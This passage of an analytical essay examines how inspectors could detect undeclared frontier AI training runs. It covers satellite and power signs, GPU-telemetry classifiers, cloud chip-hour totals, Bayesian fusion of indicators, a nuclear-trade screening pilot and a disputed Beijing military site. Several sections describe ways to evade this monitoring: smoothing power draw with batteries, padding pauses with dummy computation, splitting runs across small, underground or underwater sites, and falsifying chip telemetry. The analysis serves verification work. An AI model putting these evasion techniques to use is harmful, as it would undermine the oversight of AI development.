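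Such a site would use about 5,000 watts per square meter, three times the average of 1,600 that Guidi and colleagues calculated for hyperscale sites. High density ought to be a better sign of AI chips than total power, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives. Khazna advertised its Ajman site as designed for AI, yet the announced 100 MW and 100,000 square meters come to only 1,000 watts per square meter. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, but Epoch AI says they can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

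Researchers disagree about how well analysts can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers in satellite images. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought analysts were unlikely to be able to do so. Epoch AI has since shown that it is possible for many of the largest sites, but its researchers usually have a company announcement, a permit or a news report as well as the images. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that an analyst could reliably find even hyperscale data centers from images alone, without knowing where to look.

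Epoch AI's list is a better starting point, because every site on it has AI chips. It covers 96 data centers with 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overhead. The average site has 157 MW of IT power, enough for a current frontier run on new chips. But the list has many more sites than there are known frontier programs. It is also incomplete. On 3 December 2026, it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30–79%. Most of its sites are in the United States, where permits are easiest to find. An undeclared program is more likely to be at a site that the list doesn't include.

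### Why power does not reveal the purpose

Developers can use the same chips in the same building to experiment on a model, train it or run it for customers. A site's power capacity shows how much computing it could do, and its actual power consumption shows only how busy it is. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity for the sites it tracks. A site drawing 70% of its capacity could be training one large model or answering questions from millions of people.

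Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site as having 237 MW of IT power and the computing power of about 199,000 H100s, but its identification of Google DeepMind as the user is speculative. Some sites also have several purposes. Data Center Frontier describes Microsoft's Fairwater sites as a linked system for both training and serving frontier models.

Moment-to-moment changes in power draw might reveal more than the total. In synchronized training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange their results and then begin the next step together, so their power draw should rise and fall in unison. Chips that serve customers handle many requests that start and finish at different times, so their combined draw should be smoother.

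Hardware failures should also show up as drops in power demand, because one fault can halt the whole training run. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, each halt could have cut the site's demand by as much as 21 MW.

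Baker and colleagues suggest that power measurements may distinguish AI development from deployment. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a government is trying to deceive inspectors, though they think it might work if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The inspectors could then record what known workloads look like on those particular chips.

Few people outside the site could see the swings in its power demand. Satellites cannot measure them, and the electricity company can do so only if its meters take readings often enough. A meter that records one average every 15 minutes might register a long halt but would miss changes that last a second or two. A foreign analyst would need the company's cooperation or covert access to its data. If the site has its own power plant, the company might have no record of its demand.

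Short swings should also be easy to hide. Suppose demand drops by 20 MW for two seconds at each step. To level this out, a battery would have to absorb or supply 11 kilowatt-hours very quickly, but that is less than a typical American home uses in a day. Covering a ten-minute halt of the same size would take about 3.3 megawatt-hours. The operator could also keep the chips busy with pointless calculations during pauses.

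An operator with nothing to hide might also smooth out swings in its power demand, because sudden changes can cause trouble for the grid. The absence of swings is therefore weak evidence against training. Their presence would be more informative, but only at a site already known to be a data center, since electric arc furnaces in steelworks also draw power in bursts.

### Underground and underwater sites

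The estimates so far assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that if a state actively concealed its data centers, outsiders could not rule out one with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The upper figure is more than three times what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires.

A developer could hide a data center underground. Intelligence agencies have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, but Scher and Thiergart warn that these may not distinguish a data center from any other excavation. The developer could also power the site off the grid. Naval reactors produce from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds, so one or two could supply 32,000 H100s.

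Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s under the sea. They estimate that the chips would need about 150 MW and fill 75 to 100 sealed pods. Submarine cables could supply the power, and seawater would make cooling easier. The main obstacle is maintenance. Large training runs need technicians to replace parts and reseat cables, which is extremely hard to do on the seabed, so the operator would need a lot of spare equipment.

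Heat would probably not reveal such a site once it was running. At the usual depth of about 35 meters, even a modest current would disperse the heat enough to keep surface warming below the natural variation of 0.3–0.5°C. In calm, shallow water, the surface might warm by 0.7°C or more, which would be easier to detect.

Sound is slightly more promising. The pods' transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a sensor might detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away. But ships, wind farms, offshore platforms and pumping stations make the same sound. Investigators would probably have to scan the seabed with sonar to confirm that the source was a data center, and an alert government would likely notice the scan.

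An underwater site is easiest to detect during construction or maintenance. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that such a site would need. Analysts can track these ships by satellite and watch the few shipyards able to build the pods. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where deliveries and staff would attract less attention.

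### Small sites and a growing industry

A developer can also spread a training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. Each would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They expect a state could accept the lost efficiency, and suggest that even a 30% higher cost would not deter it.

Sites of this size are hard to recognize from above. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an automatic classifier for satellite images found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The sample is too small to show exactly where detection fails, but the equipment does change at around this size. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and a 1 MW data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

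The number of innocent sites also rises steeply as the threshold falls. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten can narrow the number above 1 MW only to between about 1,325 and 30,000.

Spreading a program across sites gives investigators more chances to find something. Suppose, for illustration, that they have an independent 5% chance of flagging each of the 20 sites. Their chance of flagging at least one is then 64%. But if they also wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary data centers, they would have about 100 false positives and, on average, one correct flag.

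A capable model may not need a large site. DeepSeek's V3 could have been trained in 90 days on roughly 1,300 H800s, which would have drawn less than 2 MW if each used 1.3 kilowatts, the figure for an H100.

The growth of data centers makes large AI sites harder to identify. Edwards quotes Gianluca Guidi, the Harvard study's lead author, as saying that companies had built new data centers and expanded existing ones since the study period ended in April 2025. The United Nations report forecasts that AI's share of data centers' energy use will reach 40% by 2030, so more of the innocent sites will contain AI chips.

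In the earlier example, 20 of 500 large sites hosted frontier programs, so a flag needed a likelihood ratio of 24 to have even odds of being correct. If the number of ordinary sites doubled and the number of programs stayed the same, the flag would need a ratio of 48. More frontier programs would offset some of that increase, but a company that builds ten data centers to serve its customers adds ten sites that resemble frontier sites and host no frontier program.

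## Telling training from other computing inside a data center

Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines show how much computing a site can do. An observer usually needs readings from the chips to find out what the site is computing. In recent tests, such readings distinguished training from other work with few errors, but most training is unrelated to frontier AI.

### How training differs from inference

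Running a finished model (inference) takes only a forward pass, in which the chips calculate the model's output from the text it is given. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each of the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to reduce its errors, and then an optimizer update, which makes the changes.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. For a model with N parameters, training therefore takes about 6N operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 2N for inference, and uses about three times as much energy.

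Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, but a chip running inference can do as much arithmetic per second by processing three times as many tokens. The chips' sensors measure electricity, not tokens, so an observer cannot identify training just by looking for chips that draw three times as much power.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, show that a single measure can mislead. They looked at how many calculations an H100 performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of 286 set-ups that involved no training, 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Some of these classified images in large batches, and others were language models processing prompts.

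Patterns over time are more informative because training repeats the same cycle. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the optimizer update makes training especially recognizable. The update depends mainly on the speed of the chip's memory, so it appears as a quieter interval in the current the chip draws.

### How well a classifier works

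Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor is. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. None of the readings reveals the AI model or its data.

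The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each. They then built a random forest, which classifies each window by combining the votes of 400 decision trees. On runs it had not learned from, it classified 98.2% of windows correctly, with a sensitivity of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of training by about 32 (its likelihood ratio), and the absence of a flag divides them by nearly 90. Accuracy fell when the researchers disguised training in ways new to the classifier.

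Gargiulo and Kulp got similar results with a different instrument. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

Training is probably harder to identify in real data centers. Rahman and Tajdari did not test data processing, or inference for many users at once, as in a busy chatbot service. They also tested only Nvidia chips, so their error rates may not apply to Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues, discussing earlier classifiers in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false positive means reporting a customer to a regulator.

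### Base rates and alarm thresholds

Suppose 1% of the activity on the monitored chips is training. Out of 10,000 windows, 100 come from training, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 303 of the other 9,900, so about 25% of its flags are correct. If 10% of the activity is training, about 78% are correct. About half are correct if the share is about 3%.

Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.4%, but more than half of their windows came from training. A site that a developer uses mainly for research might have a similar mix. A site that mostly answers the public's questions might have far less training, so an inspector there should expect many more wrong flags.

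The classifier gives each window a probability of training, and the user decides how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more training. In the table, the middle row uses Rahman and Tajdari's results, and the other two rows use illustrative rates.

| Alarm threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision if 1% is training | Precision if 10% is training |
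|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 10% | 9% | 53% |
| As reported | 98.9% | 3.06% | 25% | 78% |
| High | 90% | 0.5% | 65% | 95% |

Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a low threshold, and a cloud provider to prefer a high one. A high threshold for each window probably wouldn't make frontier training much harder to detect, even if it missed a tenth of the windows, because a three-month run produces about 260,000 of them.

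### Why a thousand readings are not a thousand tests

If the classifier's errors were independent, an ordinary job would have a 98% chance of triggering at least one false alarm within an hour, so raising an alarm after a single flagged window would flag nearly every ordinary job that ran that long. An analyst might instead multiply the likelihood ratios of the flagged windows. Two flagged windows would have a combined ratio of more than 1,000, and three would have a combined ratio of more than 33,000.

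Both calculations are unreliable, because windows from the same job resemble each other. With a false-positive rate of 3%, the classifier's errors presumably fall somewhere between two extremes. If it wrongly flags 3% of the windows in every ordinary job, an hour of readings would easily distinguish such a job from training. If it wrongly flags every window in 3% of ordinary jobs, an hour of readings would be no better than 30 seconds.

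Rahman and Tajdari's 26,496 windows came from only 1,396 runs, and neighboring windows overlapped by half. When they split the data for testing, they kept all the windows from each run together, so the classifier was not tested on runs it had trained on, which could have inflated its score. Still, their evidence about false positives comes from at most 537 runs, and they report error rates per window, not per job.

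Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, show how to reach one decision about a whole run. They worked with simulated power readings for an entire facility, divided into five-minute windows. For each window, they calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference windows that looked at least as much like training. They then multiplied a running total by

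e = 1 / (2√p).

A window with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while one with a p-value of 1 halves it. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the alarm sounded three times, a false-alarm rate of 0.15% per day.

That rate holds only if real inference resembles the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues note that some ordinary work also has a regular cycle, such as running a model on a large batch of stored questions. Such a job could look like training in every window, and the total would keep growing until the alarm sounded.

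Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a simpler rule on a real H200. The detector was trained only on permitted work and raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows looked different from that work. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but at that rate, monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

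Such a detector also needs a complete record of the operator's normal work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the record, the monitor signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A company that starts offering a new service could cause false alarms in the same way.

### Detecting training is not detecting frontier training

Even a perfect training detector would flag a university group fine-tuning a small model, a bank training a fraud-detection model, or a start-up adapting a free model to read contracts. These are true positives for the detector but false positives for an analyst looking for frontier programs.

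Rahman and Tajdari's own training runs were all of this kind. They included small image classifiers and the language models BERT and GPT-2. The largest runs trained models with 70 billion parameters on no more than eight chips. Eight H100s running for 90 days could perform about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, one forty-thousandth of the computation in a current frontier run. The researchers expect training across many machines to remain distinctive because the chips must communicate so much, but they have not tested this.

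Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 train models and one is a frontier developer. Suppose also that the classifier makes one decision per customer, with the same error rates as before. It flags 989 of the customers who train models and 275 of the others. About 78% of the flagged customers train models, but only about one in 1,300 is a frontier developer.

Frontier developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers before each update. Generating these answers is inference, so a classifier may label much of this work as something other than training. An analyst who counted only the hours labeled as training would underestimate the program's size.

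### Adding up chip-hours by customer

The obvious way to tell a frontier developer from a university group is by how much computing each uses, and cloud providers already measure this. To bill its customers, a provider must know how many chips each one rented, of what type and for how long. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. An analyst can reverse the earlier chip formula to calculate the computation in each rental, then add up all of a customer's rentals. As long as the estimate of utilization is not too low, the total is an upper limit on the computation in any single job, whatever the customer was doing. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours.

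The table compares four illustrative customers.

| Customer | H100s and rental time | Chip-hours | Upper limit (FLOP) | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 64 for a week | 11,000 | 1.5 × 10^22 | Training |
| Chatbot company | 40,000 for 90 days | 86 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | Inference |
| Fine-tuning service | 35,000 for 90 days | 76 million | 1.1 × 10^26 | Training |
| Frontier developer | 320,000 for 90 days | 691 million | 1.0 × 10^27 | Training |

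A threshold of 10^26 FLOP excludes the university group, and the classifier would probably exclude the chatbot company. Neither test excludes the fine-tuning service, although it trains thousands of small models for its clients and none near the frontier. Heim and colleagues suggest also looking at data traffic between machines, which would help here because two machines that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same job. The fine-tuning service's machines would form many small groups, while the frontier developer's would form a single very large group.

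Suppose, again for illustration, that 20 of the cloud provider's 10,000 customers use at least 70 million chip-hours in 90 days. They are the frontier developer, four companies that train many smaller models, and 15 that mostly run inference. If the classifier were applied only to these 20, it would flag about five customers, one of them the frontier developer. Precision would rise from less than 0.1% to about 18%, and five customers are few enough to investigate.

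The period over which the provider adds up chip-hours also affects the number of false positives. A one-week total could miss a large project split into many jobs, but over a long enough period, any steady customer will reach the threshold. About 5,300 H100s in constant use would perform 10^26 FLOP in 18 months, and a company could easily use that many to serve its customers.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) extends the method across several cloud providers. It suggests a first threshold of about 10^24 FLOP for individual jobs, well below the legal limit, because several smaller jobs may belong to one large run. The providers would then combine each customer's jobs and refer the customer for inspection if the total, or the rate of computing, was high enough for a frontier run.

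Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms to miss fewer training runs. They argue that a false alarm does little harm because so few companies can afford frontier training. This seems too optimistic. They want the limit on the rate of computing to be low enough that a frontier model would take at least three or four years to train. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit would be about 2,600 H100s, and many companies that could never afford a frontier run can rent that many.

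According to Morrison Foerster, the American remote-access rule sets its threshold by capacity, not hours of use, so the threshold gives little information about how much computation a customer has done.

### The access this requires

Adding up chip-hours requires the cloud provider's cooperation. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that these providers verify their customers' identities, and that they share reports with each other or with a regulator. According to CNAS (2026), American law does not yet require cloud providers to verify their customers or to give the government that information.

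Classifying the work also requires trustworthy readings. The chips' own sensors are fairly accurate when nobody interferes with them. Rahman and Tajdari compared them with a meter at the wall socket of a desktop computer and found that, during ordinary work, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall. A cloud provider that is checking a customer can read the sensors itself. But a provider that is itself under suspicion could falsify the readings, because it controls the software that reports them.

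Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume hardware that protects the readings from tampering and proves which chip they came from. Monfared and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current chips offer little of this. They propose inferring how busy a chip is from the timing and memory behavior of test calculations, without trusting the chip's own counters. An inspector could also install an external probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's, but that requires physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence at the site.

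An undeclared site offers none of this access. Inspectors can't attach a probe to a chip or ask for billing records if they don't know where the site is or who runs it. Intercepting the site's internet traffic probably wouldn't help much either. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the distinctive traffic of a training run, the chips' exchange of model updates, stays on the site's internal network. The outside connection carries only occasional transfers, such as downloads of data and software, which many ordinary companies also make.

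## Combining indicators without counting the same evidence twice

To find an undeclared site, an analyst has to combine outside signs (indicator fusion), such as hiring, funding, permits and satellite images. This is easy to do badly because many of the signs have the same cause.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The simplest rule extends the odds formula from one indicator to several:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × ... × LRₙ,

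where each LR is the likelihood ratio of one indicator. Adding logarithms gives the same answer and is easier on paper. In base 10, prior odds of 1 to 499 are −2.70, a ratio of 3 adds 0.48, a ratio of one-third subtracts 0.48, and even odds are 0.

Suppose a company shows three signs, each with an illustrative ratio of 3. Together they seem to have a ratio of 27, which raises the probability of a frontier program from 0.2% to about 5%. Six such signs would have a combined ratio of 729 and raise it to 59%. In principle, then, enough weak evidence can substitute for strong evidence.

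But the rule assumes that the signs are independent within each group. Among frontier programs, seeing one sign must not change the chance of seeing another, and the same must hold among ordinary companies. Otherwise, the correct ratio for a second sign is

P(E₂ | E₁, F) / P(E₂ | E₁, N),

which compares how often the second sign appears among frontier programs and among other companies that already show the first.

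Suppose the three signs are a burst of hiring, a purchase of training data and a lease on data-center space, and that the company did all three because it had just raised a lot of money, as any company raising that much would. The analyst has then learned only that the company raised the money, so the combined ratio is 3 instead of 27, and the probability of a frontier program is about 0.6% instead of 5%.

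### Drawing the common cause

A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows such causes. Each fact is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. In this example, one arrow runs from "frontier program" to "large funding round", because a program needs money. Three more run from the funding round to the hiring, the data purchase and the lease.

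Suppose that 60% of frontier programs and 20% of other companies raise a large round, a ratio of 3. Each of the three signs appears at 90% of companies that raised one and 10% of those that did not. These numbers are also illustrative. The chances of seeing all three signs are

P(all three | F) = 0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.438,

P(all three | N) = 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.147.

The combined ratio of the three signs is 2.99. Each sign alone has a ratio of about 2.2, so multiplying them would have given 11. Adding more effects of the funding round could never push the ratio above 3, because these signs are evidence only that the round took place. If the company announces the round, the ratio is 3 and the other signs add nothing.

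A sign does add evidence if the program also causes it directly. Suppose that, among companies with a large round, 70% of those with frontier programs and 10% of those without advertise for engineers to run very large training clusters. The advert then has a likelihood ratio of 7, which is multiplied by the round's ratio of 3 to give a combined ratio of 21.

The network also reduces the number of probabilities the analyst has to estimate. Ten yes-or-no signs can occur in 1,024 combinations, and nobody could learn how common each combination is from 20 known programs. If the signs share a single common cause, the analyst needs only 22 probabilities besides the base rate, two for the cause and two for each sign. The analyst still has to decide where the arrows go, and leaving out a common cause would again count the same evidence twice.

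The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a system for combining indicators, modeled on how money laundering is monitored. It would gather company records, hardware purchases, customs data, building permits, grid-connection requests, job adverts, satellite images and water use. The post calls the idea very raw. Building any large data center would produce most of these signs, so a site that showed all eight would very probably be a data center but might have nothing to do with frontier AI.

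Dependence can also make a sign more informative. On Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a cooling tower has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.3 on a large commercial building but up to 33 on a smaller one, where towers are much rarer. An analyst who used the same ratio for all buildings would overrate cooling towers on large ones and underrate them on smaller ones.

### A two-stage screen

Suppose an analyst screens the 10,000 companies and 20 frontier programs from the earlier examples in two stages, starting with the evidence that is cheaper to collect. The first stage uses hiring, funding and data purchases, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The second uses chips and power, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates are illustrative.

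| | Frontier programs | Other companies | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| After the broad stage | 19 | 1,996 | 0.9% |
| After the chip-and-power stage | 17 | 20 | 46% |

The two likelihood ratios are 4.75 and 90, which multiply to about 428, almost enough to bring the odds to even. If the analyst skipped the broad stage and checked every company's chips and power, they would flag 18 companies correctly and 100 wrongly, a precision of 15%. Including the broad stage triples precision and reduces the number of expensive chip and power checks by 80%, but misses about one more program.

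All this assumes that the chip-and-power check is no more likely to flag an ordinary company that the broad stage has already flagged than any other ordinary company. That is doubtful, because a company with a billion dollars and hundreds of engineers is much more likely to rent a lot of chips, whatever it does with them. The next table changes only the false-positive rate of the chip-and-power check.

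| False-positive rate of the chip-and-power check among companies that passed the broad stage | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 46% |
| 3% | 60 | 22% |
| 5% | 100 | 15% |

In the last row, every ordinary company that the chip-and-power check would wrongly flag also passes the broad stage. The broad stage therefore still saves work but no longer improves precision. As with large computing sites, the remedy is to measure the second false-positive rate among ordinary companies that have passed the first stage.

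Misses can be related too, because a program that hides its hiring will probably also hide its power supply. The 90% sensitivity may therefore not apply to the programs the analyst most wants to find. Chips and power are close to being one sign, because a given number of chips needs a roughly predictable number of megawatts. Measuring both helps catch a mistake in either figure, but the analyst should not multiply their likelihood ratios.

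### Requiring every sign or accepting any one

Many screening systems use simpler rules, such as flagging every company that shows at least one sign on a list, or only companies that show all of them. Suppose there are three independent signs, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. These rules perform very differently when applied to the same 10,000 hypothetical companies.

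| Rule | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sign | 19.8 | 2,705 | 0.7% |
| At least two signs | 17.9 | 279 | 6% |
| All three signs | 10.2 | 10 | 51% |

Requiring all three signs gives a short and fairly reliable list, but it misses half the programs, and a program can stay off the list by hiding just one sign. A program would have to hide all three if any one sign were enough to flag it.

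These differences depend on the signs being independent. If the three signs always occurred together, every rule would give the same result as one sign alone: 16 correct flags, 998 wrong ones and a precision of 1.6%. An analyst who requires three signs and still gets a long list of innocent companies should suspect that the signs share a cause.

Counting only the signs a company shows also ignores the missing ones, which are evidence against a program. With these rates, a company that shows two signs and lacks the third has a combined ratio of about 14, compared with 64 if the missing sign is ignored.

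### A trial with nuclear trade

No one seems to have published a test of a system that combines public signs to find hidden AI programs. The nearest equivalent comes from nuclear smuggling, where the goods are also dual-use and the buyers also hide among ordinary companies. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year pilot by two nonprofits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS).

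The data were commercial shipping records that name the sender and receiver of each shipment. C4ADS held more than 800 million of them. The labels were companies that the US Commerce Department or Japan's trade ministry had already listed as buyers for weapons programs. Arterburn and colleagues warn that such lists are not a representative sample of the companies involved.

Screening by product code was of little use for finding new suspects because the codes were too broad to separate nuclear-related goods from others. The analysts had more success with trading patterns. In an earlier study of Pakistan, C4ADS started with 55 listed organizations, identified their foreign suppliers, and found 3,080 new names by looking for those suppliers' other Pakistani customers.

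Sharing a supplier with a weapons program is a weak sign, so C4ADS examined the names further. It judged 46 Pakistani organizations to be at high risk of buying illicitly for the nuclear program, according to WorldECR (2020). While the research was under way, the US government listed at least six of the companies C4ADS had identified. That is 0.2% of the 3,080, or 13% of the 46 if all six were among them. Deccan Herald's *India, Pakistan nuclear procurement networks larger than thought, study shows* notes that the study does not suggest the companies it names broke any law.

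The pilot then tested two kinds of machine learning. A random forest learned to recognize shipments by listed companies even when the records contained misspelled names. In one batch of 6,179 new shipments, it flagged 46, and after about an hour of checking, analysts found two were wrong. This is a precision of 96% on the easier task of recognizing companies already on a list. The model did poorly at finding new ones.

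The researchers used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. They trained it on shipments by companies with no reported link to a weapons program, so it should reconstruct ordinary trade well and unusual trade badly. Analysts then looked at the shipments with the largest reconstruction errors and drew 50 leads from 4.3 million rows of data. The US government later listed at least four companies that they had found using the model.

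If each lead was a different company, at least 8% were correct in the limited sense that the government agreed. The true precision could be much higher, since officials may not have investigated the other leads or may have had reasons not to list them. Nobody knows how many illicit buyers were in the data, so sensitivity can't be calculated.

The government's listings may not be an independent check either. Deccan Herald reports that earlier C4ADS research often led to law enforcement action. If officials listed a company partly because C4ADS had pointed it out, treating the listing as confirmation would count the same evidence twice. The number of listed companies is also a little uncertain. Arterburn and colleagues report "at least ten", while NTI's *Machine Learning Boosts Capacity to Expose Illicit Nuclear Trade, New Study Finds* reports "as many as ten".

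One of the analysts' leads was a company about half an hour from an enrichment plant. It had imported lathes, valves and heat exchangers, but did not appear online or in company registers. The manual method had missed it because it had never traded with a listed company. The United States later took action against two of its suppliers. All of this is consistent with a front company, but a small machine shop could also account for much of it.

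A related project with C4ADS shows how training data can hide the base rate. Gunn's *Using Machine Learning to Tackle Arms Proliferation In Russian Trade Data* describes a model trained on 25,000 shipments by 59 known arms exporters and 250,000 shipments by other companies. The model produced 50 new names, many of which turned out to have military-related entries in a Russian company register.

In that training set, the prior odds were 1 to 10, so a well-calibrated score of 50% from such a model implies a likelihood ratio of 10. If the true prior odds are 1 to 499, the same evidence gives a probability of about 2%. Analysts who train a model on a balanced set of AI companies would have to make the same correction before reading its scores as probabilities.

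Gunn also acknowledges a larger problem, which is that the 59 labeled exporters were legal, so the team had to assume that illegal exporters would look similar. Anyone training a model on OpenAI and Anthropic would likewise have to assume that secret programs look like those two companies.

### The military complex outside Beijing

A military complex is under construction about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, argues that it could hide a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human abilities.

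The underlying facts come from a Financial Times investigation, which El Cronista published in Spanish as *China está construyendo un complejo militar diez veces más grande*. Satellite images showed a site of about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon, where construction had begun in mid-2024. American intelligence believes it will be a wartime command center with bunkers for China's military leaders. Guards had closed nearby hiking areas, and signs forbade entry.

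Webster argues that the site has room for an enormous data center, that its military purpose justifies heavy security, and that satellites can't see underground construction. A nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. Webster also accepts that the complex is probably a command center. In what the article calls a preliminary, non-specialist review, Webster reports finding no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

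The useful comparison is therefore between a command center that contains an AI campus and one that does not.

| Feature | Fit with a command center | Fit with an AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 acres | Good, though very large | Possible, but far more land than the computers need |
| Secrecy | Expected | Expected if the program is covert |
| Deep tunnels and reinforced concrete | Expected, as protection from attack | Unnecessary for computing, and makes cooling harder |
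| Location near Beijing | Expected, close to the leadership | Poor, unless closeness to the leadership matters |
| No known large power supply or cooling plant | Expected | Unexpected once the site is running |

The site's size is weak evidence either way. At the densities given earlier for data centers, the buildings for a current frontier run would cover 1% to 5% of it. Webster compares the complex with a 92-acre campus that Meta plans in Louisiana, but 92 acres is almost exactly 4 million square feet, which looks more like the buildings' floor space than the land area.

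The command-center explanation also has a precedent, since China's main underground command post was already in the Western Hills outside Beijing in 2000 (Pike, 2000, *Yuquan Shan Mountain*). A former senior American intelligence official expects the new complex to replace that post, according to a Financial Times passage quoted in the forum thread *Beijing Military City*. But El Cronista reports that some experts doubted the ground was suitable for bunkers, so this explanation isn't certain either.

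The location counts somewhat against an AI campus. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a Chinese policy of sending computing to the west of the country, where power is more plentiful and the climate cooler. A government that wanted to hide a training run would also have less conspicuous places to put it than a new complex that American intelligence was already watching. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a count of more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024.

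In a Bayesian network, arrows would run from both "command center" and "AI campus" to "secrecy" and "tunnels". An analyst who knew only that the army was digging tunnels at a guarded site might reasonably become a little more suspicious of an AI program. Learning that the site is a command center removes most of that suspicion, an effect statisticians call explaining away, because the command center already accounts for the tunnels and the secrecy.

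The news reports amount to one report, because AsiaNews (2025), Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025), El Cronista and the forum thread all repeat the Financial Times. The experts the newspaper quoted may not be fully independent either, since at least two had studied satellite images of the site, probably the same ones. One of these, the former government imagery analyst Renny Babiarz, spoke only of "several possible underground facilities".

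The public evidence gives little reason to think the complex is more likely to contain an AI campus than any other large, secret Chinese military site, but it does not rule one out. More evidence of tunnels would not help. A large new substation, a power plant, pipes to the lake or a shipment of chips traced to the site would be much more informative.

### Recording evidence against a hypothesis

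Webster points out that China would try to conceal a covert program, so the lack of evidence does not disprove one. That is true, but it limits what the hypothesis can gain from any other evidence. The probability before looking must equal the average of the probabilities after looking:

P(F) = P(F | E) × P(E) + P(F | not E) × P(not E).

If finding a large substation would raise the probability of an AI campus, then looking properly and not finding one must lower it. If concealment were so good that an analyst would never find anything, searching would leave the probability at the base rate.

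How much an absent sign matters depends on how likely the analyst was to see it. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of frontier sites and 30% of other candidate sites have a large substation. If recent, sharp images show 90% of these substations, failing to see one has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. If old or blurred images show only 20% of them, the ratio is 0.86, so failing to see one is very weak evidence. Builders usually install cooling and electrical equipment late, so its absence at the Beijing complex in 2025 is much weaker evidence than its absence at a finished site would be.

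Financial Times reporters found no mention of the construction site on the Chinese internet, where a commercial project would normally appear. That absence is evidence against a housing development, but it doesn't help distinguish a command center from a secret data center, since neither would be publicized.

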